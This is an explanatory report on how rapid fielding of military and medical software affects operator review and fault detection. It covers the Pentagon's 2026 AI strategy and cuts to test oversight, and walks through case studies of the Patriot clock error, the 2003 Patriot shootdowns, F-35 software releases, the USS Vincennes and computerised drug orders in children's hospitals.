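# How rapid software fielding affects operator review and failure detection in safety-critical systems

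## What is rapid fielding, and how fast does software now reach operators?

Fielding means delivering a system, or a new version of it, to the people who use it in real operations. Rapid fielding does this on a schedule that shortens, overlaps or skips the usual testing, training or approval. It carries the most risk in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. Two safeguards limit the harm from faulty software in these systems. Operators check its output before acting on it, and engineers find and repair faults after release. Rapid fielding may weaken both safeguards, but more frequent releases also deliver repairs sooner, so it could either help or hinder engineers in finding and repairing faults.

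Since 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has openly pushed for faster fielding. Its leaders want to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within a month of their release. Over the same period the department has cut the staff who oversee its weapons tests.

### One control room and four intervals

In an ambulance control room, a program might read each emergency call and recommend an ambulance, and a dispatcher accepts or changes the recommendation. If the program uses machine learning to rank the ambulances while the dispatcher decides, it is an AI decision tool. The dispatcher's check is called operator review. Review time is the number of person-minutes available to check one output. For example, two dispatchers who receive 40 recommendations an hour have 120 person-minutes, or three per recommendation. Tempo is the number of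 decisions per hour that commanders or events require, whatever software is in use. A motorway pile-up raises the tempo even if the program has not changed.

Suppose a new version arrives on Monday with an old map that still shows a demolished bridge. The error is a latent fault, a defect in a fielded system that nobody has yet recognised. On Tuesday an ambulance has to turn back at the river and reaches its patient late, and the dispatchers blame traffic. On Friday one of them notices that all the ambulances that were late that week had been heading for the same bridge. The detection lag, the time from a fault's first harmful effect to its recognition as a fault, is three days. If the corrected map reaches the last control room on the following Wednesday, the correction lag, counted from Friday, is five days.

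An operational test might have revealed the problem with the bridge beforehand. In such a test, real users try the system under realistic conditions, and someone other than the developer judges the result. A sceptical dispatcher might also have caught the problem, but people are prone to automation bias, which means they accept a machine's output without enough checking or miss problems it fails to flag. A manager can find out how often dispatchers catch bad recommendations by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the real recommendations and counting how many they catch.

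Haste could shorten four intervals in this control room: the time from development to first use, the update interval between versions, the review time for each recommendation, and the time from a failure to its repair, which is the detection lag plus the correction lag. Whoever writes the fielding policy sets the first two directly, for example by requiring the control room to install each new version within 30 days.

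Managers cannot set review time by order in the same way. It depends on how many recommendations arrive, how many dispatchers are on shift and how fast the calls come in. A fielding policy affects it indirectly, for instance when a new version produces twice as many recommendations for the same staff. Managers can only partly control the time from failure to repair. They can speed up the delivery of a corrected map, because it travels through the same channel as any other update, but they cannot schedule when somebody notices the bridge.

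Dispatchers could therefore be rushed in a control room that updates its software once every five years, and have plenty of time in one that updates weekly. Evidence that people check poorly when rushed applies to quick releases only if the releases cause the rush.

### The usual sequence, and the routes round it

In the slower US military process, the developer and the programme office first run developmental tests, often with engineers at the controls, to establish whether a system meets its specification. Next, in operational testing, troops like those who will use the system run it in near-combat conditions, and a test agency separate from the developer judges the results. Units then train on the system and learn its limits. Finally, an official approves full production or general release. For a major weapon programme, US law forbids production beyond a low initial rate until operational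 testing is complete. Software also needs an authority to operate, which certifies that it is secure enough for a government network. One such authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), a commentary in the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks. In practice the stages overlap, and a unit may train on a system before testing ends.

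Three routes avoid some of this. One, for urgent operational needs, is open to commanders who report a gap that could lead to deaths or the failure of a critical mission. Under the department's Instruction 5000.81, the aim is to field a solution in less than two years, with testing tailored to the deadline.

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016. It has two branches. Rapid prototyping programmes must produce a prototype that works in an operational setting within five years. Rapid fielding programmes use proven technology and must begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years. Five years is quick only compared with major weapon programmes that take a decade or more.

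The Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department set out in Instruction 5000.87 in 2020, is much faster. A programme has one year from the first commitment of funds to get a usable release into operation, and must then deliver new capability at least once a year. It is the only one of the three routes whose rules limit the time between updates as well as the time to first use.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

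A one-year limit looks slow beside the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The memorandum was one of three on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, which the law firm Holland & Knight wrote for contractors.

The most specific order on speed concerns AI models. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a primary criterion for future purchases of models. The order requires the ability to deploy models that quickly but does not oblige any particular unit to switch, although War on the Rocks summarised it as a requirement to adopt frontier models, the most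 capable ones on the market, within 30 days. The same commentary says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 did mandate the deployment of new models within a month. Frontier models change every few months, so a unit that adopted each new one would see its tool change several times a year.

Hegseth also ordered the removal of "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. The blockers he listed include test and evaluation, certification, data sharing, authorities to operate, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which the under secretary for research and engineering convenes monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from statute, so it cannot waive the legal requirement for operational testing of major weapons. It can waive more of the requirements for systems that few statutes cover, including a good deal of AI software.

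The strategy rests on seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to strike execution. Project leaders must report progress every month, using "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" set by the Chief Digital and AI Office. These metrics appear to cover two kinds of speed. Deployment velocity measures fielding. The memorandum doesn't define operational cycle time, but it appears to mean how quickly a unit gets from information to action, which is much closer to tempo. Hegseth also ordered metrics for usage and mission impact, which will mainly determine future funding. He ordered none for error rates or the time it takes to find a fault, although an office could include both under mission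 impact.

Hegseth argues for this speed on the premise that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He says commercial models improve so fast that a force using one that is months or years old has fallen behind, and that many approval rules are left over from older information technology and ways of fighting. Because operators learn what a tool can do by using it, he wants the department to give it to them, gather their feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. In his view, failures along the way speed up the learning. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes a November 2025 speech in which he had described the same trade-off more bluntly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in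 order to decrease operational risk."

Some critics of the strategy accept much of this. War on the Rocks called the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue, and an authorisation process of 12 to 18 months cannot keep up with models that change within weeks or months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, also criticised the old way of testing. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations to the department, including that testers join programme planning early, that testing proceed in repeated rounds and that users give their views throughout. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO's recommendations would move testing into the development cycle, which would shorten schedules without removing the tests.

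The comparison of risks is the weakest step in Hegseth's argument. He does not estimate either risk or define "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what its makers and users intend, so he probably means that a somewhat unreliable model now is better than a more reliable one later. That may well be true for GenAI.mil, where an error in a draft letter takes a few minutes to fix. But the memorandum applies the same rule to lists of targets, where an error can be irreversible.

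A War on the Rocks commentary adds that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, contrary to Hegseth's own goal, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and they bypass tools they distrust. It also warns that fluent, precise recommendations can lead operators to defer too much. Both could happen, with different operators or at different stages of use, but they call for opposite remedies, and the commentary offers no measurements of which is more common.

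It is also uncertain whether the strategy has met its own timetable. Hegseth gave the seven projects six months, until 9 July 2026, for a first demonstration by the users who would take them over. In August, a War on the Rocks commentary said the department had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The commentary is the only source for this claim, and it goes too far in saying that the department had made no statement. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the department announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June. The system scans intelligence and offers commanders options within seconds, while a human keeps authority over targeting. However, a launch announcement falls short of a demonstration by users, and the department described the system's testing and operational evaluation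 as still to come.

The Pentagon has since issued more orders. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. AI-written code could shorten the time before testing begins. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out its details, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

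### Fewer people to test and monitor

More frequent releases require either more testing overall or less testing per release. The department began to reduce its capacity for independent test oversight some months before it announced the 30-day target. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has overseen the operational testing of major weapons and reported on it to Congress since 1983. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office was cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and argued that the surplus functions hampered the rapid deployment of the best systems to the troops.

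Part of the staff has since come back. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation, shows 45 authorised posts in January 2026. Its rows add up to only 89 posts before the cut, 37 short of 126. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished, since the table has no row for either.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. According to Military Times, GAO found reasons for this besides the staff cuts: some tests were complete, some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and in some cases the office had judged that oversight was no longer necessary. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on the fast middle-tier route, which fall outside the office's formal mandate.

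Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields where they lacked expertise. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because work on a support contract had stopped. They feared that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests, and that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

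These views come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO reported a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty system getting through. A staffing audit could hardly have found such a case, because a fault that a smaller office misses stays hidden until it causes harm, and someone must then trace the harm back to the fault.

Outsiders now have less public information to work with. By 31 July 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released. The letter is political and hostile to the cuts throughout, but the disappearance of the reports is a matter of fact. According to the letter, the department had also not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy. The cuts to the test office were part of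 a much wider reduction in staff. The department shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026).

For AI, the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office does much of the assurance work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the division's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. That month, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which drew on GAO's findings. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, and the council through which the department's components share problems had not met between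 late 2024 and August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the staffing, but its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, which included tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from six projects had identified risks in using them in an operational environment, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of several hundred is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The finding about monitoring is the most relevant to detection lag, because without monitoring a fault is found only when an operator, or someone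 it has harmed, happens to notice it. The department's guidelines encourage monitoring, but the director of GAO's review told KJZZ that they take the form of a memo. The Barrier Removal Board could waive a requirement of that kind.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the most widely reported AI decision tool now in military use. Project Maven, which GAO calls a flagship AI project, began in 2017 to automatically detect and identify objects in imagery and video, so that analysts could focus on anything abnormal or significant. The Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that combines data streams and intelligence from separate systems for commanders and speeds up target selection. It can also run commercial language models. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

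About 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026. By 22 September the figure had passed 100,000, a senior defence official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to Epic Fury, in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and said the department was extending the tool to all its commands and the National Guard Bureau. In March the deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the department's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

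The number of users shows how widely Maven has spread, but not how often the software changes, how many of the 100,000 work on targets and how many on logistics, or how much training the newcomers had. It does show that about half the people using Maven in September had less than nine months' experience with it, and more than half if any of the January users had left. The replacement of older systems may matter as much. Where analysts could once compare the output of two programs, one fault in a shared platform can now mislead everyone who relies on it. However, a single platform is also easier to repair everywhere at once.

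The effects of Maven's growth are hard to measure because the growth came during war. War brought Maven tens of thousands of new users, but it also raises the number of decisions, the pressure on the people making them and the number of mistakes. War is therefore a confounder, a factor that can create a false link between the speed of fielding and the rate of failure because it affects both. A rise in targeting errors during 2026 would not by itself show that Maven's rapid spread had caused it.

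## What happened when military software was fielded or changed in a hurry?

Many accidents with older military software also happened in wartime, so investigators faced the same confounder. But they could trace a single failure through the code, the crew and the orders, which nobody can do with a count of Maven's users. Their findings on two failures of the Patriot air defence system, on the F-35 fighter and on the cruiser USS Vincennes help separate the effects of haste from those of doctrine, training and design.

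### The clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the air base nearby, but it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 in Europe, and to move to a new site after a few hours. In the Gulf, the Army kept it in fixed positions and used it against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. To adapt it, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama changed the software six times between August 1990 and February 1991. Crews had to shut a battery down for one to two hours to install each change.

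When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and searches only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time moves the range gate away from the missile.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers kept only 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The software therefore used about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1 and lost about 0.0000000954 seconds at each tick. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was about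 0.34 seconds.

GAO put the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres. But at the Scud speed GAO gives, 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second), a missile covers only 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. GAO's distances imply a speed of 2,000 metres per second, which GAO does not explain.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
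|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 | 250% |

The discrepancy does not affect the outcome. A Patriot loses its target once the range gate has shifted by 50 per cent, and recordings from Israel showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would have reached 50 per cent after 20 hours and five times that limit after 100 hours.

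Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992 that truncation alone cannot explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software converts both times with the same slightly low number, the errors almost cancel. Over one second, the interval is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. Skeel reported that one of the wartime changes had stopped the errors from cancelling. To cope with fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where it was needed. The computer then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, so the whole error accumulated since the last restart went into the prediction.

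If Skeel is right, the truncation had been in the code for about 20 years and became dangerous only when a wartime change improved part of the code but not the rest. He does not name his informants, and GAO, whose staff examined the code, does not mention the incomplete change. But his account explains why an error of one part in a million moved the range gate at all, and GAO's does not. Haste may not have caused the omission, since programmers with plenty of time also miss lines of code, but it probably reduced the chance of catching it. A test run of about a day would have been long enough to reveal the problem, and GAO mentions an endurance test only among the steps the Army took after the attack.

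Data from Israeli Patriots in the field exposed the fault. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their systems, but US commanders had decided against it because they feared that the recorders could shut the system down. The project office received the Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. The correction lag at Dhahran was therefore at least 15 days, including ten for delivery. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story based on internal Army documents, adds that the new tape had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so it was apparently in the country, but not at the battery, when the Scud hit.

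The crew could have managed without the tape by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On 21 February the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said a software change was on its way, but it did not tell them how many hours were too many. Officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough to lose a target. They had not calculated how long that was from the Israeli data, which by simple proportion gives 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran began its 100-hour run at about the time the message went out.

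The Associated Press gives a harsher account, in which technicians never alerted operators because they thought the problem was minor. GAO's version is probably more accurate, since its investigation came later and was more thorough. In both versions, nobody told the crew when to restart.

Operator review could not have helped much, because a missile outside the range gate never became a track that the crew could check. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, and he could see that the battery's radar was not tracking it. At the speed GAO gives, a missile would take about 20 seconds to cover that distance.

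Army investigators concluded only that the clock error was the most likely cause of the failure at Dhahran. Even if the Patriot had tracked the Scud, it might have missed, since critics doubted that Patriots hit many Scuds at all. With those reservations, Dhahran supports both sides of the argument about speed, because a hurried change probably created the fault and faster delivery of the fix could have repaired it in time.

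### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Gulf War left the Army with great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, rather than waiting for approval as it does in semi-automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use this mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched it on against Scud missiles during the war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, warned in a 1992 paper of the dangers of relying on automatic mode.

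During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, causing no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

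The crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. Their computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. They queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They then fired, as their rules allowed. The board believed that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

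One or two of the eight contributory factors that the board listed show signs of haste, in deploying the battery. It was operating before its communications equipment had arrived from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board considered that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The poor connection may also explain why nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

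Doctrine had a larger part in the shootdown. The criteria in the Patriot's software covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That makes sense under a mass missile attack, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defence, noted that in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would fire at about four friendly aircraft.

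Identification failed both on the ground and in the aircraft. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in the war and had shown the same weakness in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The military already knew about the problem, so discovering it did not require a new fault-finding process.

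Hawley writes that the Army reduced both the training and the experience level of Patriot operators after 1991. The British board called the crew fully trained, but added that the training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. These judgements differ but are compatible, since a crew can complete training that leaves out what it will need.

The clearest example of a hurried change in 2003 was a correction made after the loss of the Tornado. Commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready. This procedure had been in use for ten days at most when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at a battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer meant only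 to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so returning the launchers to ready allowed the system to fire, and the first available launcher did. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

Rapid fielding explains little of this, because Patriot had been in service for 19 years and Hawley had given his warning 11 years earlier. But people can cut corners in slow programmes too. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents in the Texas National Security Review, cites an earlier GAO finding that the Army had continued producing Patriot although tests had revealed major problems. The British board's complaint about the classification criteria even supports faster updates, because a version adjusted to Iraqi weapons before the invasion might have prevented the loss of the Tornado.

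Fixes after 2003 were also slow and incomplete. The Army began teaching crews to question the Patriot system's classifications, and the Air Force took over the authority to fire. But training did not become much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software.

### The F-35's software releases

The F-35 programme planned to update its software often. Under what it calls an agile framework, developers build a version, pilots fly it and report problems, and the developers fix them in the next version. *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) covering fiscal year 2025, compares plans with results for the last three software releases for jets with the older of two computer systems.

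| Release | Versions planned | Versions needed | Planned fielding | Actual fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022, without all planned capabilities |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | No date by the end of September 2025 |

The first interval between updates was planned to last 13 months but lasted eight, because 30R06 came late and 30R07 came on time but incomplete. The second was planned to last 10 months but had already lasted 40 by the end of September 2025. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) also describes years of delay and rising costs in the wider Block 4 modernisation effort.

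Operational testers halted work on 30R08 in February 2024, citing two critical deficiencies and unstable software, as DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* recorded in its account of the previous fiscal year. They resumed limited testing that October but did not begin full mission tests until September 2025. During fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports on the release, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign that developers were not properly checking existing functions after each change. According to Skeel, the Patriot's clock error arose similarly, when a change in one place upset a calculation elsewhere. With the F-35, however, test pilots encountered the new errors before the squadrons did.

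The jets with the newer computer system arrived a year late, but this was still rapid fielding in the sense that matters for safety, because units received them before the usual tests. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had planned to deliver the first of these jets in July 2023 but had to park them because the software did not work satisfactorily on the new hardware. A year later the services began to accept them with a cut-down version of the software that disabled combat functions the older jets already had. DOT&E had estimated that dedicated operational tests would start about two years after the first deliveries. By the end of September 2025 the programme had delivered 158 jets with the new system, and none of those in US service was ready for combat. The services reduced the risk by accepting the jets for training.

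F-35s flew missions over Iran in March 2026 while these upgrades were stalled, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). The article wrongly applies DOT&E's description, mostly "unusable," to the newer jets' software. DOT&E was describing 30R08, the release for the older jets, and meant that it was unusable for further operational tests. The jets over Iran were probably flying an earlier release that squadrons already had.

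In fiscal 2024, a Marine Corps squadron in California found a series of faults in new jets that the factory should have caught, but these were production faults and are weak evidence about software releases. In-flight resets are more relevant, because unstable software can force a pilot to restart the mission systems in the air, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots tend to under-report them after landing, so the official reliability figures leave out many of them. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording in every annual report since fiscal 2022. The Patriot systems used in 1991 also lacked a built-in recorder, and the project office learned of the drift only because Israeli crews had attached their own recorders.

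A finished update can also take a long time to reach everyone. A new version of the F-35's logistics software, meant in part to fix cybersecurity problems, began to reach units in June 2024. The programme expected the last units to receive it between July and November 2025, 13 to 17 months later. It then planned to release the successor software every six months and spend 18 months developing each release, so developers would be working on about three releases at once.

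The F-35 programme office objects that DOT&E's criticism highlights shortcomings "without adequately addressing the corrective actions" the office has taken, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*. DOT&E's account of fiscal 2025 describes a plan for frequent releases that overran its schedule, and a test team that could stop a bad release. It does not link any accident or combat loss to a software release. The test team carried out only three of the nine cybersecurity tests it had planned for the year, mainly because so many of its cyber specialists had left.

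### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had gone to investigate reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had not been developed in a hurry, as the Navy had awarded the main contract to the RCA Corporation in 1969. But the crew had only four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on their radar and the decision to fire, according to *Machine Failing*.

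The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Vincennes crew acted against correct information, whereas the crew in the Tornado case accepted a wrong classification from the computer.

Official inquiries mainly blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an Iranian attack, which they said led the crew to interpret the data to fit. Later studies gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays. The screens had no indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued fiercely for such an indicator in the mid-1970s, without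 success.

In another reconstruction, Aegis may have automatically changed the number the crew used to identify the airliner and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received data on a descending aircraft.

More time would have helped with some of these problems, since further altitude readings would have given operators a chance to notice that the airliner was climbing. But if they were asking about the wrong number, they could have kept getting readings for the wrong aircraft however long they watched.

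Aegis had a long development, but its testing was limited. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO published an investigation that it had begun the year before. It found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and that the version under test differed from the one in service. In other trials, crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the threats they would face. Vincennes is therefore a poor example of a well-tested system, but it does show how little time a crew can have to check the output of software that was not fielded quickly.

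*Machine Failing* argues that slow development was itself a cause of the shootdowns by the Vincennes and, in 2003, by Patriot systems. It blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements first and users try the system only near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the Aegis software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The article contrasts this approach with Kessel Run, an Air Force software effort that worked in short cycles and whose software supported the evacuation of Kabul in 2021.

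If this argument is right, frequent releases could make a system safer, provided that developers change the next version in response to users' complaints. The evidence is thin, because the article compares three accidents, chosen because they were accidents, with one success. That comparison cannot give a failure rate for either method. The F-35 also fits the argument poorly, because its developers worked in short cycles with regular feedback from test pilots and still broke functions that had worked before.

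The table below compares the four cases by the four intervals. A dash means that the investigators gave no usable figure.

| Case | Development to first use | Update interval | Review time | Failure to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | In service since 1984; clock fix released 5 days after the Israeli warning | About one month | None, because the Scud never became a track | Detection lag unknown; correction lag at least 15 days at Dhahran |
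| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | In service for 19 years | – | About one minute for the Tornado | IFF weakness known before the war and still unfixed afterwards |
| F-35 | 13 months from first test flight to fielding for 30R06 and 30R07; over 45 months for 30R08 | Planned: 13 and 10 months; actual: 8 months, then over 40 | – | 19 months from the halt in testing 30R08 to the start of full mission tests |
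| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Main contract awarded 19 years before the shootdown | – | About four minutes | Engineer requested the missing altitude indicator in the mid-1970s; repair date unknown |

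## What do fast rollouts in hospitals, aircraft and computer networks show?

The military inquiries explain individual failures, but they cannot show whether hurried releases usually do harm. Hospitals provide better evidence on that question because they treat thousands of patients and record how many die. In the 2000s, three American children's hospitals replaced handwritten drug orders with software, and doctors at each compared deaths before and after the change. The hospital studies lack dated records of when people noticed a problem and when they fixed it, but such records exist for a fault in an airliner and another in a security program.

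### Drug orders in three children's hospitals

With computerised physician order entry (CPOE), doctors enter orders for drugs, tests or treatments on a computer, which sends them to the pharmacy, laboratory or ward. This avoids illegible handwriting, and the software can warn about excessive doses. American hospitals came under pressure to install CPOE after the Institute of Medicine published a prominent report on medical errors in 1999.

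The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerised order entry throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. It wanted to be one of the first children's hospitals in the country to enter every order by computer, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006). *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) is a retrospective study of 1,942 children who had come to Pittsburgh from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died, or 2.80 per cent. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died, or 6.57 per cent, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate.

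After adjusting for other factors linked to death, Han and colleagues found that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high under the new system. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.94 to 5.55, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The unadjusted ratio was about 2.4. Because adjustment widened the gap, the later patients were probably not sicker on the measures used.

Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's main authors, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that writing an order by hand took seconds, but ordering for a child in intensive care could now take 10 to 20 clicks. He also said that the doctor could not add another order while a pharmacist was working on one, and that nurses, who had previously taken urgent drugs from a dispensing machine near the bed, now had to wait for an order to go through the computer. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order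 system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that doctors could no longer enter orders before a child arrived and that the hospital had moved all its drugs to the pharmacy. These delays would matter most for a child who arrived in shock and needed several drugs within minutes.

An earlier study at the Pittsburgh hospital, by contrast, had found that injuries from drugs fell after the system arrived. Dr Eugene Wiener defended the system by citing falling medication errors and said he did not believe "a single patient died because of this", Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT* reported. Software that prevents wrong doses can also delay the right ones, so deaths can rise while medication errors fall, and a hospital that counted only errors would miss the increase.

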